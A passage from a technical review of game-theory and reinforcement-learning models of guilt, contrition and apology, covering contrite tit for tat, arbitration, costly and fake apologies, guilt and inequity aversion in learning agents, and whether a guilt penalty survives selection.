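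Unconditional defectors exploit both generous tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift. At b = 2, each of these strategies cooperates with a defector about half the time, so it loses 0.5 points a round while the defector earns 1. A contrite player loses one point in the first round and nothing after that. Sigmund reports that generous tit for tat spreads only after ordinary tit for tat has reduced the number of defectors. Once generous tit for tat is common, unconditional cooperators can invade, followed by defectors. Win-stay, lose-shift resists unconditional cooperators because it keeps defecting after it defects against one by accident.

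It also matters whether the players move at the same time. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that if players take turns and make errors, no cooperative strategy based only on the last round's moves is evolutionarily stable. The result does not apply to contrite tit for tat, because that strategy also uses standing, which carries information that the moves alone do not. Boerlijst and colleagues proved that contrite tit for tat is stable in the alternating game too, and all their simulations of that game ended with it or a similar strategy.

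### When the players disagree about who is in the wrong

Standing works only if both players agree on it. Two contrite players who cooperate in round 2 can disagree about B's standing if A mistakes B's cooperation for a defection.

| Round | A | B | What A believes | What B believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | both in good standing | both in good standing |
| 2 | C | C | B in bad standing | both in good standing |
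| 3 | D | C | both in good standing | A in bad standing |
| 4 | C | D | B in bad standing | both in good standing |
| 5 | D | C | both in good standing | A in bad standing |

A defects in round 3 to punish an offence that never happened. B sees this as unprovoked and retaliates in round 4, which A takes as a second offence. Each believes its own defections are justified, so neither is ever contrite. They average 0.5 a round, as two tit-for-tat players do after a slip.

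Generous tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift both recover from the same misperception, because neither requires agreement about blame. Boerlijst and colleagues also devised Prudent Pavlov, which behaves like win-stay, lose-shift but returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It labels its own defections and ignores its partner's standing. It recovers from errors of both kinds, but a slip leads to five defections in all, and an unconditional defector can exploit it every third round.

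Misperception may be the more common problem among people. Boyd and Mathew (2021), in *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors*, point to evidence that people judge fairness and blame in their own favour. They keep contrition but add an arbitrator. In their model, an agent that means to cooperate sometimes defects without realising it. Its partner sees the defection and asks the arbitrator what happened. If the arbitrator confirms the complaint, the offender falls into bad standing; otherwise the complainant does. Whoever is in bad standing accepts one retaliation, and cooperation then resumes even if the ruling was wrong, because both players follow the ruling.

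Wrong rulings do discourage complaints. When errors are rare, a complainant that wins gets to defect once and saves c, while one that loses suffers a retaliation and loses b. If a is the probability of a correct ruling, complaining is worthwhile when ac > (1 − a)b, which gives

a > b / (b + c).

Boyd and Mathew report this threshold, which is 75% at b/c = 3 and 80% at b/c = 4, so a more valuable partnership needs a more accurate arbitrator. When half of all attempts to cooperate fail, 90% accuracy is enough to deter deliberate defection. A coin toss would make the players agree but could not sustain the rule, because the ruling has to reflect what agents actually do.

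When arbitration was accurate enough, the arbitrated rule resisted invasion by defectors, cooperators, generous tit for tat, win-stay, lose-shift and the best strategy found that used only the last round. More complicated strategies might still invade. Charging a fee of one tenth of c for the arbitrator made little difference, but at half of c the required accuracy approached 90%, because agents could save the fee by overlooking offences. Agents might also make false accusations on purpose, and a rule that relies on honest complaints has to withstand them.

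### Contrition in groups and on networks

Agents don't need to track standing if they remember enough moves. Yohsuke Murase and Seung Ki Baek designed such a strategy in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020). An agent using it accepts punishment after defecting by mistake, punishes a partner's defection once, and otherwise follows rules that keep the partner from earning more than the agent. The agent needs to remember three rounds, because with a memory of only two, a partner could exploit the same forgiving moves.

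*Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2020) extends the strategy to groups. With n players, the extended strategy needs a memory of 2n − 1 rounds, which is 5 rounds for three players and 19 for ten. It did well in simulated evolution with two and three players.

On a lattice each agent still plays its neighbours in pairs, so contrition doesn't need a longer memory there. The payoffs suggest that it would resist defectors better than social guilt. In the earlier block of nine agents among defectors, with ten-round games, b = 2 and no slips, a contrite agent in the middle of a side earns 2.90 points and the defector facing it earns 0.20. With social guilt, including its costs, they earn 2.12 and 0. Unconditional cooperators inside the block would have no advantage over contrite agents, because contrite agents don't lose γ at the start of every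 game.

Disagreement does more damage when standing becomes a public reputation and agents decide whether to help someone based on how that person treated others. Under one such rule, Stern Judging, agents earn a good reputation by helping those with good reputations and refusing those with bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) shows that the benefit-to-cost ratio this rule requires grows without limit as errors increase. When agents keep private opinions instead of sharing one public record, mistaken judgements create disagreements that can last. In *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity with private assessment*, several cooperative rules were evolutionarily stable without errors, but once errors were common enough to matter, only unconditional defection was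 stable, even when the benefit was 20 times the cost.

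## Can guilt be faked, and is repair better than self-punishment?

A contrite player regains its standing by cooperating while its partner retaliates. An apology could be quicker, because the partner could forgive the player before the next round instead of retaliating. But if an apology alone is enough to earn forgiveness, agents that intend to defect again will apologize too. Partners that forgive them lose points every time. Once selection has removed those partners, apologizing no longer helps sincere agents either.

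### Why expense alone doesn't make an apology sincere

An apology is informative only if sincere agents gain by making it and pretenders don't. In *Guilt for Non-Humans*, Pereira and colleagues appeal to the biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, which holds that a signal can be reliable because sending it requires a sacrifice. But a sacrifice isn't enough if pretenders gain more from forgiveness than sincere offenders do. Suppose that nine rounds remain, that b = 2 and c = 1, and that giving up points once earns permanent forgiveness. A sincere offender would gain 9 points from mutual cooperation, so it would give up as many as 9. A pretender would gain 18 points by defecting in every round, so it would give up as many as 18. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the pretender would therefore also deter the sincere offender.

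The penalty therefore has to hurt a repeat offender more than a reformed one, and the simplest way to do this is to impose it for each offence. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, compares someone who apologises and then cooperates for years with someone who plans to offend again straight away. The repeat offender has to bear the penalty after every offence, rather than once for a long period of cooperation.

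If each offence lowers the offender's payoff by γ, reforming is better than pretending when γ > c. In the 2017 model, the same condition kept out players who accepted this loss but didn't reform. When γ is between c and b, pretending is still better than losing the partner, because a pretender gets b − γ a round instead of 0. A pretender would do better not to apologise only if γ > b.

A second way to hurt pretenders more is to make their apologies less convincing, as in Robert Frank's account. O'Connor doubts that guilt is very hard to fake, because unlike anger or fear, it has no characteristic facial expression or posture. *The Evolution of Guilt* (O'Connor 2016) considered costly apologies, apologies that nobody can fake, and combinations of the two. Later models quantified both approaches.

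### Apologies backed by an agreement

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, made the apology a form of repair, in which the offender pays γ to its victim. Games lasted ten rounds on average, with b = 2 and c = 1, and each intended move had a 5% chance of turning into its opposite. The sincere strategy proposes an agreement to cooperate before the first round and pays ε to arrange it. It always means to cooperate, and it compensates its partner if it defects by mistake. A partner that defects without apologising ends the relationship and owes a penalty, δ. The other strategies are:

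- Unconditional cooperators accept the agreement and apologise for their mistakes.
- Unconditional defectors refuse the agreement.
- Fake committers accept it, defect in every round and apologise each time, so they are unreformed payers whose payments go to the victim.
- Fake apologisers accept it, defect and don't apologise, but are happy to receive apologies from others.

The team then removed the agreement, along with its cost and penalty, and added a cooperator that never apologises for its mistakes. With γ = 2, ε = 1 and δ = 2.5, the long-run shares were:

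| | With agreements | Without agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere apologisers | 75% | 23% |
| Fake apologisers | 6% | 48% |
| Unconditional defectors | 10% | 18% |
| Fake committers | 5% | 8% |
| Unconditional cooperators | 4% | 0% |
| Cooperators that never apologise | not included | 2% |

The price of the apology deals with fake committers. If w is the probability of another round and α is the error rate, sincere apologisers risk-dominate fake committers when

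γ > c + 3ε(1 − w) / [4(1 − 2α)]

which is about 1.08 in the example. The small addition to c makes up for the cost of arranging the agreement, which fake committers leave to others. The price does nothing about fake apologisers, who never pay it. Only the penalty δ deters them, and it has to rise with γ, or else walking away would become cheaper than apologising.

Han and colleagues calculate that, without a penalty, sincere apologisers could risk-dominate fake ones only if b were more than six times c. This pessimistic result depends heavily on how they average payoffs. A fake apologiser takes about 2 points from a sincere partner before the relationship ends. They divide this by the rounds the relationship lasts, which is fewer than two, so the fake apologiser earns about 1.05 a round, more than the 0.95 that sincere apologisers earn with each other. Averaged over a ten-round game, the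 gain would be only about 0.19 a round, and sincere apologisers could resist fake ones without any agreement. The published average makes more sense if an offender can move straight on to a new victim, because losing one partner is then a weak threat.

The result with agreements held up when the team added tit for tat, generous tit for tat and win-stay-lose-shift as competitors. The sincere strategy was the most common at every error rate tested, up to 20%. Without the sincere strategy, unconditional defectors prevailed.

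### Why a cheap apology can be worse than none

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, gave agents more choices. An agent could propose an agreement, accept one or refuse. It could cooperate or defect while the agreement lasted. If the agreement broke down, it could cooperate every round, defect every round, or respond to its partner's last move. Arranging an agreement cost 0.25 and breaking one cost 4, with b = 2 and c = 1.

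Without apologies, the most successful agents kept to the agreement until somebody defected, then took revenge by defecting for the rest of the game. Revenge raised cooperation overall, but one mistake could ruin a good partnership. The team then let agents apologise by paying the victim an amount γ and be forgiven. Once γ reached c, the most successful agents were those that cooperated, apologised for mistakes and forgave others who apologised. They did best when γ was between c and the penalty for breaking the agreement. In the version where agents could always go on playing without an agreement, with an error rate of 10%, they stayed ahead until γ was about 7, after which revenge did better again.

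Below c, pretenders took over. They entered agreements, defected in every round and gave up the small amount required each time. Cooperation fell below the level that revenge had achieved without apologies.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues derive two limits that γ must exceed when there are no errors. The limit is c against a pretender that helps pay for arranging the agreement, and c + 3ε/4 (about 1.19 here) against one that only accepts other agents' proposals. The second limit assumes a single-round game. If the agents pay ε once for a ten-round game, the added term falls to a tenth of its size and the limit is about 1.02, which matches the 2013 formula when there are no errors.

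In a further version, each agent had its own γ and its own minimum payment for forgiving others. Agents that demanded more than they were willing to pay always did badly, presumably because two of them would never forgive each other. Selection favoured roughly the same range of payments as before, so the agents did not need an outside authority to set the payment for an apology, but they still needed the agreement and its penalty.

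### When partners sometimes detect a fake

*When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) combines the two ways of deterring pretenders. Apology in its model is self-punishment, not repair. The game is the usual donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, but with one point added to every payoff. In the main simulations, games lasted 20 rounds on average and 1% of moves were errors.

A guilt-prone agent in this model starts by cooperating, apologises if it defects by accident and forgives partners that apologise. If a partner defects without a believable apology, the agent defects against that partner for the rest of the game. A faker always defects and always apologises, and each of its apologies is believed with probability p. The other strategies are always cooperating, always defecting and the grim trigger, which never forgives a defection and never apologises.

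With errors left out, their payoffs imply that guilt-prone agents can keep out fakers when

γ > b(1 − w) / (1 − pw) − (b − c).

If fakes always succeed (p = 1), this reduces to the familiar γ > c. The condition becomes much weaker as soon as some fakes fail. In a 20-round game, the lowest γ that works is:

| Share of fake apologies believed | Lowest γ that keeps out fakers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
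| 99% | 0.68 |
| 95% | 0.03 |
| 90% | none needed |

In the model, a faker loses its partner's cooperation for the rest of the game after one failed apology, and sincere apologies never fail. The model also keeps deducting γ from the faker's payoff after its partner has stopped believing it. If the deductions stopped then, the third figure would rise only from 0.03 to 0.05. The result depends more on the assumption that sincere apologies never fail. If partners sometimes rejected those too, guilt-prone agents would also lose good partners.

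Guilt-prone agents can keep fakers out of an established population more easily than they can take over a mixed one. Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations for each setting, starting from random mixtures of guilt-prone agents, fakers and the two unconditional strategies, and counted how often guilt-prone agents took over. When partners believed 95% of fakes, guilt-prone agents did best at a γ of 0.4, and at 90% they did best at 0.2. When partners believed fewer fakes than that, any γ above zero reduced their chances. The best values are well above the minimum in the table, probably because fakers in a mixed population can also exploit unconditional cooperators, and a higher γ reduces what they gain by doing so. Raising γ for fakers alone always helped guilt-prone agents.

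Unconditional cooperators undermined social guilt in the 2017 model but are not a threat here. They defect by accident like everyone else but don't apologise, so a guilt-prone partner eventually stops cooperating with them. By the published formulas, an unconditional cooperator among guilt-prone agents earns about 34 points in a 20-round game, while guilt-prone agents earn almost 40 with each other. However, the model leaves out a cooperator that apologises for its mistakes and never retaliates. Such an agent would earn exactly what guilt-prone agents earn with each other, so it could become common by chance, which would allow defectors to spread.

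In *Apologies as Signals*, Ho (2012) reached related conclusions using economic theory instead of evolutionary models. Ho modelled relationships between partners who differ in two hidden characteristics. The theory predicts more apologies in long relationships, early in relationships and between well-matched partners. Long relationships favour apologies in the evolutionary models too, because the offender has more future cooperation to regain. The prediction about timing is new. Apologies are plausibly more common early on because they can change a partner's opinion most when the partner has little other evidence.

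### How people respond to apologies

The best-known direct test of costly apologies is a 2009 experiment by Ohtsubo and Watanabe. According to Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, costlier apologies seemed more sincere, so people forgave the offender more often. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fischbacher and Utikal in which apologies worked because they helped reveal whether the offender had meant harm. Showing remorse wins leniency, but O'Connor adds that it also makes others more likely to conclude that the person committed the offence.

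*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger test, a field experiment with 1.5 million Uber customers across the United States whose rides had been late. The most effective apology included a coupon for a future trip. Some apologies were worse than sending nothing, particularly when a customer received them repeatedly. The models would predict this, since a company that keeps apologising for the same failure looks like an unreformed offender. The coupon result is weaker evidence for the signalling theory. A coupon shows that the company is willing to lose money, but it also compensates the customer and makes the next ride cheaper, and any of these could bring customers back.

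*Predictable and predictive emotions* starts from the observation that people known to have broken a stranger's trust often regain it with promises and apologies that require no sacrifice. If only sacrifice distinguished sincere offenders from pretenders, this should rarely happen. One possible explanation, based on Rosenstock and O'Connor's table, is that in a long relationship even a slight ability to detect fakes can replace most of the sacrifice. This cannot explain forgiveness between strangers who will meet only once more.

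People also seem to treat self-punishment as a substitute for repair. In 2009, Nelissen and Zeelenberg found that guilt led people to punish themselves when they had no way to compensate the victim. They called this the Dobby effect, after the self-punishing house-elf in Harry Potter. If people prefer to compensate the victim when they can, the 2017 guilt model describes what they do when they can't, since γ is always wasted in that model.

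### What repair saves after a mistake

Suppose two agents with b = 2 and c = 1 have been cooperating, and one defects by accident. The offender gains 1 point compared with cooperating, and the victim loses 2. The table shows what each has lost by the time cooperation resumes, assuming the victim forgives immediately after a payment.

| Response to the mistake | Lost by the offender | Lost by the victim | Lost in total |
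|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit for tat | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Self-punishment, γ = 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Repair, γ = 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Repair, γ = 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Repair destroys no points beyond the one lost to the mistake. Contrition adds a second defection, and self-punishment destroys a further 1.1 points without compensating the victim. The offender loses the same γ under self-punishment and repair, so they deter deliberate defection equally well.

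### What happens if the guilt cost goes to the partner

The 2017 model can be changed in the same way, so that γ goes to the partner instead of being destroyed. The following results are calculated from the payoff matrix of Pereira and colleagues, not taken from a published simulation. They show what one agent of each kind earns per round among social-guilt agents in the earlier ten-round game, at γ = 1.1.

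| | γ is destroyed | γ goes to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Social-guilt agent | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Unreformed payer | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Unconditional defector | 0 | 0 |

Two social-guilt agents both defect in the first round and pay each other γ, so the payments cancel. *Guilt for Non-Humans* had predicted in 2016 that guilty agents would recover the extra cost of their apologies from the apologies of others.

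A social-guilt agent also pays γ once to an unconditional cooperator or an unreformed payer. All three therefore earn 0.11 more than before, and the differences between them stay the same. Social guilt still needs γ > c to keep out unreformed payers, and a cooperator still has an advantage of (γ − c)/Ω. Only the comparison with unconditional defectors changes, because they receive no payment. Social guilt now risk-dominates defection whenever

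(Ω − 1)(b − c) > 0,

which is always true in a repeated game. The old upper limit on γ, which was 9 in the example, disappears.

This helps less than it might seem to, because cooperators had already made most of that range useless. The same fixation formula gives these long-run shares for social guilt:

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1.1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ is destroyed | 15% | 67% | 0% |
| γ goes to the partner | 2% | 68% | 5% |

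At γ = 1.1, repair raises guilty agents' payoffs but barely helps them persist. A lone social-guilt agent's chance of taking over a population of defectors rises by only about half a percentage point, and cooperators replace guilty agents as easily as before. At γ = 10, guilty agents can bear what they give up in repair, since they get it back from each other, but cooperators then replace them so quickly that defectors still dominate about 83% of the time.

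The fall at γ = 0.5 is more worrying, because setting γ too low does more lasting damage under repair than under self-punishment. When γ is below c, unreformed payers replace social-guilt agents under either arrangement. Under self-punishment, defectors soon replace the unreformed payers. Under repair, unreformed payers pay each other and so lose nothing, which leaves a defector only the neutral 1% chance of taking over. Unreformed payers then hold the population about 88% of the time, compared with 14% under self-punishment, and they apologise and compensate each other every round without ever cooperating.

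Repair also makes private guilt worse, because a private-guilt agent feels guilty about defecting on a defector and would compensate the defector for the first round. At γ = 1.1, the defector's income from such a partner would rise from 1.80 to 1.91 a round.

### When being a victim pays

Repair can give an agent a reason to want to be harmed, which self-punishment does not. A cooperator that is cheated and then compensated gets γ − c in that round, compared with b − c from mutual cooperation, so it earns more from being cheated if the compensation γ is greater than b. With b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 3, it gets 2 points instead of 1. An agent could then profit by provoking its partners or by making itself easy to harm.

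A payment between c and b avoids this because it makes the offence unprofitable without leaving the victim better off than under cooperation. Full compensation means γ = b, the highest payment at which the victim does not profit from being cheated. At b = 2, the guilt cost that worked best in the 2017 model, about 1.1, would cover just over half of the victim's loss if paid to the victim.

Payments in the published apology models reach and even exceed this limit. Han and colleagues set γ = 2 in their main example, which compensates the victim exactly. In the 2015 model, apologies worked best at payments from 1 to 4, so victims profited over much of that range. No strategy in either model could exploit this, because agents could not provoke or invent an offence. If agents pay whenever a partner claims to have been harmed, a false claim earns the claimant γ, however small γ is, whereas a false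 claim that triggers self-punishment earns the claimant nothing.

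## Do agents that learn by reward keep a sense of guilt?

The agents in the apology models follow a fixed rule until they copy a different one. A reinforcement learner instead starts without a rule. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns to prefer those that bring more reward. Guilt can be a term that lowers this reward when the agent harms a partner, so the agent learns to avoid the harmful action.

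### A penalty inside the reward

Most studies of learning in the prisoner's dilemma use Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s that it can distinguish, such as the number of neighbours that cooperated last time. After every round it updates the value of the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [reward + w · max Q(s′, a′)]

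The learning rate α sets how far one new experience shifts the old value. The last term is the best value available in the next situation, s′. The discount factor w sets how much that future value counts, so an agent with w = 0 considers only the present round. The agent usually takes the action with the higher value, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random, so it keeps testing the alternatives.

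An imitator has to know what its neighbours earn, while a Q-learner needs only its own reward. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites behavioural experiments in which imitation could explain about 62% of people's choices, so neither kind of model is likely to explain everything people do.

Learning differs from imitation in a way that is important for guilt, because the penalty can be separate from the material loss. In the imitation models, including that of Cimpeanu and colleagues, the two are the same. The designer of a learning agent can instead subtract the penalty from the reward the agent learns from and leave its material payoff unchanged. The agent "feels" such a penalty only in the sense that it affects learning without taking away any points.

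### Felt guilt in the donation game

Let f be the felt penalty. With b = 2 and c = 1, the learner's reward for one round is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect, with private guilt | 2 − f | −f |
| Defect, with social guilt | 2 − f | 0 |

A private penalty above c makes cooperation the best choice for a learner, as anticipated guilt does for an agent with a fixed rule. At f = 1.5, a learner with w = 0 and a steadily cooperating partner learns to value cooperation at about 1 and defection at about 0.5. If it explores in 1% of rounds, it defects in only 0.5% of all rounds, and the felt penalty averages less than 0.01 points a round.

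In material terms, though, defectors can exploit this learner as easily as they can exploit an unconditional cooperator. A larger felt penalty would only make it cooperate with them more reliably.

Social guilt offers more protection if the learner can recognise its partner, for example by the partner's last move, because it then learns to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. When f exceeds c, each player does best by matching the other, so the dilemma becomes a coordination game.

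A learner that can't tell its partners apart has to choose one action for all of them. If a share q of them cooperates, social guilt makes cooperation the better choice when

qf > c.

The share of partners that must cooperate falls from two thirds at f = 1.5 to one tenth at f = 10. Since a felt penalty does not reduce the learner's points, it does not have the kind of upper limit that ruled out γ = 10 in the well-mixed model. However, a very large penalty makes such a learner cooperate in a population of mostly defectors.

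### Guilt aversion and inequity aversion

Economists had written a felt penalty into players' preferences before anyone gave one to deep-learning agents. Battigalli (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, a paper written with Martin Dufwenberg, defined guilt aversion as a dislike of letting others down. For two players, the agent's utility is

own payoff − θG,

where θ is its sensitivity to guilt and G is the disappointment it has caused. The partner's disappointment is

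D = max(0, payoff the partner expected − payoff it received),

and G is D minus the smallest D the agent could have brought about by acting differently. The agent therefore feels no guilt about a disappointment it couldn't have prevented. In a second version, guilt from blame, the agent minds only whether the partner ends up believing that the agent let it down.

Suppose that a partner in the donation game expects help with probability q. If the agent withholds help, the partner receives qb less than it expected, so the agent cooperates when

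θqb > c.

At θ = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, cooperation requires the partner to think that help is more likely than not. High expectations and cooperation therefore support each other, as do low expectations and defection. Battigalli shows more generally that any materially efficient outcome can be an equilibrium if the players are sensitive enough to guilt.

This condition does not depend on the partner's own conduct. A defector that expects help causes as much guilt as a cooperator that expects it, so in a single round, guilt aversion is as easy to exploit as private guilt.

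Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave learning agents a different social term. In a group of N, agent i subtracts two amounts from its reward:

α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) and β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

Here α is a weight, not the learning rate, and each sum runs over the other agents' rewards rⱼ. The first amount penalizes an agent for being behind, which the team compares to envy. The second, "advantageous" inequity aversion, penalizes it for being ahead, which they compare to guilt. In the donation game, an agent that defects on a cooperator finishes b + c ahead, so it cooperates if β > c/(b + c), a threshold of one third in the example. An agent is never ahead of a defector, so it defects against defectors, as an agent with social guilt does.

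Hughes and colleagues tested these terms on five deep-learning agents in two video games. In Cleanup, agents collect apples, which grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby, and never if agents strip an area bare. Because the agents earned apples at different times, the comparison used running averages of recent rewards.

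In Cleanup, groups in which all five agents had the guilt term solved the problem, with two agents consistently doing much of the cleaning. Delaying the guilt signal removed this benefit, which suggests that the term helped by giving agents an immediate reason to avoid acts whose harm would otherwise show up only later. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly. Envy worked better because envious agents fined those who took too much, and one envious agent in a group of five was enough. But each fine took 50 points from its target and 1 from the agent that imposed it, so the group lost a large part of its harvest to fines.

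Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation needed a whole population of them. The guilt term should protect an agent in the donation game, where the agent can refuse to help a defector. In Cleanup, however, clean water helps every agent, and a cleaner cannot withhold it from those who never clean.

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, returned to guilt aversion and gave agents the beliefs it requires. Each agent estimates what its partner will do and what the partner expects of it. From these it calculates the payoff the partner is hoping for, φ, and after the game it subtracts

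θ × max(0, φ − payoff the partner received).

They tested this in the Stag Hunt. In one version, two players who hunt a stag together get 40 points each, and two who both hunt hares get 20 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 30 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting the stag together is stable without any guilt, but so is both hunting hares, which is safer for a player who doubts that the other will hunt the stag.

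If the guilt weight θ is large enough, the worse outcome, in which both agents hunt hares, is no longer stable. An agent that switches to the stag raises its partner's payoff from 20 to 30 but lowers its own from 20 to 0. If the partner expects at least 30, guilt outweighs this loss when θ is above 2. If the partner expects only 22, θ has to exceed 10. Nguyen and colleagues used θ = 200, at which any expectation above 20.1 is enough. At that value, a shortfall of 10 points lowers the learner's reward by 2,000, which could not be taken from its material payoff because nobody can earn more than 40 in the game.

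Guilt-averse agents that kept updating their beliefs about the partner's expectations cooperated more than those that didn't, especially when both started out unlikely to cooperate. In a small grid world, purely self-interested learners did not learn to hunt the stag. When the agents started near the hares, guilt-averse learners reached cooperation faster than inequity-averse ones.

These results don't carry over directly to the prisoner's dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, an agent whose partner hunts the stag earns most by doing the same. Guilt only has to get both agents to hunt the stag, after which neither gains materially by dropping it. In the donation game, a form of prisoner's dilemma, an agent always gains c in the current round by dropping its guilt.

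### Who keeps the penalty in place?

A felt penalty lasts as long as the designer keeps f fixed, no matter how much payoff the agent loses because of it. It can disappear only if a trainer, or the agent itself, starts adjusting f to raise material payoff.

Suppose agents with private guilt meet at random and a share q of their partners cooperates. An agent whose penalty f is above c cooperates and earns qb − c a round, while one with f below c defects and earns qb. Lowering the penalty past c therefore gains the agent one point a round in the example. Other changes to the penalty have little effect on its payoff. Agents with f = 1.5 and f = 10 behave almost identically, so the penalty can drift up or down at random until it falls below c. The agent then earns more by defecting, so a trainer who looks only at that agent's payoff has no reason to restore the penalty.

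An agent that controlled its own penalty might still keep it. If it judged its future actions by its current reward, with f = 1.5, defecting on a cooperator would be worth 0.5 and cooperating would be worth 1, so removing the penalty would seem like a mistake. It would remove the penalty only if it judged those actions by material payoff.

The penalty can survive material selection if agents that have it mostly meet one another. Suppose an agent meets a partner with the same penalty with probability r, and otherwise a random member of the population. The penalty then raises its payoff when

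rb > c,

so r must be above one half in the example. The penalty can also survive if a trainer gives every agent the same one and selects on the group's total. Raising f above c for everybody lifts each agent from 0 to b − c.

Repeated interaction can make guilt unnecessary. Against a tit-for-tat partner, which retaliates in the next round, cooperation earns more reward than defection even without a guilt penalty if wb > c. A trainer would keep the penalty for an agent too short-sighted to learn this, but a patient agent would do as well without it. The delayed-signal result in Cleanup fits this view of guilt as a substitute for foresight.

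Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let selection shape the social term. They trained 50 agents in groups of five on Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent learned from its apples and fines plus an extra reward, which a small neural network calculated from everyone's recent earnings. This network stayed fixed while the agents learned within a game, and selection changed it over a much longer period, based only on material results.

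| Reward networks | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Close to zero in Cleanup, about 400 apples in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected on that agent's return | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| None | Cooperative agents together | Same as with no network in random groups |
| One per agent, selected on that agent's return | Cooperative agents together | Very high in both games |
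| One for the whole group, selected on the group's return | Random | As high as with cooperative agents together |

When groups formed at random, selection on individual returns tended to make the social terms selfish. Grouping cooperative agents together helped only if they also had social terms. Both results agree with the donation-game conditions, although the evolved terms weren't necessarily guilt. In Cleanup, the final network seems to have just rewarded agents when others did well. The agents also knew exactly what everyone earned, and the matchmaker ranked their cooperativeness accurately.

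An agent cannot remove another agent's fine by changing its own reward. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained deep-learning agents that fine one another for harmful acts and fine less often when fining has failed to help. In their public goods game, five agents can each contribute 1 point to a pool that is tripled and split equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point and loses 0.4. If the four others each fine a non-contributor more than 0.1, contributing becomes the better choice, and in the experiments fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation. Here too, the designers keep the rule in place, because a fixed formula decides when the agents punish and they cannot learn to stop punishing to avoid the expense.

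### A guilt weight taken from people

A trainer may also aim for something other than a high return. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to make agents as cautious on a partner's behalf as people are. They used data from a brain-imaging study in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner too. The participants regularly rated their happiness, which dropped more after a partner's bad result when they had made the choice than when the partner had. Mehta and Shah estimated this extra drop at 1.118 and used it as the guilt weight.

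Two learning agents then took turns choosing for both over 20 rounds. The one choosing received the reward

(own payoff − θ × partner's shortfall) / 30,

with the shortfall counted only after a risky choice. The shortfall is the amount by which the partner's payoff fell below the lottery's average, or zero if it didn't. This resembles guilt aversion, with the lottery's average in place of what the partner actually expected. Mehta and Shah compared four weights. In the table, welfare is the two agents' total return per 20-round game, and the last column adds the felt penalty back to it.

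| Condition | θ | Share of safe choices | Welfare | Felt penalty | Welfare plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0.101 | 22.7 | 0 | 22.7 |
| Arbitrary constant | 0.5 | 0.150 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 22.5 |
| Full shortfall | 1 | 0.398 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 23.2 |
| Fitted to people | 1.118 | 0.459 | 18.4 | 2.9 | 21.3 |
| People | – | 0.484 | – | – | – |

The agents with the fitted weight came closest to people and had the lowest welfare, 18.4 compared with 22.7 for the selfish agents. Most of that difference is probably not a material loss, because the welfare figure seems to subtract the felt penalty already. The agents with θ = 0.5 made only about one more safe choice in 20 rounds than the selfish agents, yet their welfare was 2.3 lower. One changed choice could hardly cause so large a loss, while the felt penalty of 2.1 accounts for nearly all of it. With the penalty added back, the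 fitted agents lost about 1.4 points, or 6%, by choosing safely more often.

The match with people is weak evidence for the fitted weight itself. The weight's standard error is 7.39, so a conventional 95% interval runs from about −13 to 16 and includes all four weights tested. The human estimate is also in happiness points per bad outcome, but the reward applies it to points of payoff. Mehta and Shah used a single training seed per condition, so the 1,000 test games in each can't be used to estimate how much the results would vary with retraining. The safe-choice rate does rise with every increase in θ, which makes an effect of the penalty plausible.

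Both players in the lottery face the same odds, so, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, the choice with the best average payoff for one also has the best average payoff for both, and guilt only makes the agents more cautious. A trainer selecting on material return would have no reason to keep the guilt penalty, even if the whole group shared one weight for it. Mehta and Shah point out that welfare alone would have favoured the selfish agents. Guilt stays in this system because its designers wanted the agents to resemble people.

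### What learners do on a lattice

Q-learning studies on lattices mostly use the payoffs R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + t and S = −t. These payoffs define a donation game in which cooperating costs t and gives the partner 1 + t. At the common setting of t = 0.1, the benefit is 11 times the cost, compared with 2 or 4 times in the guilt models on networks.

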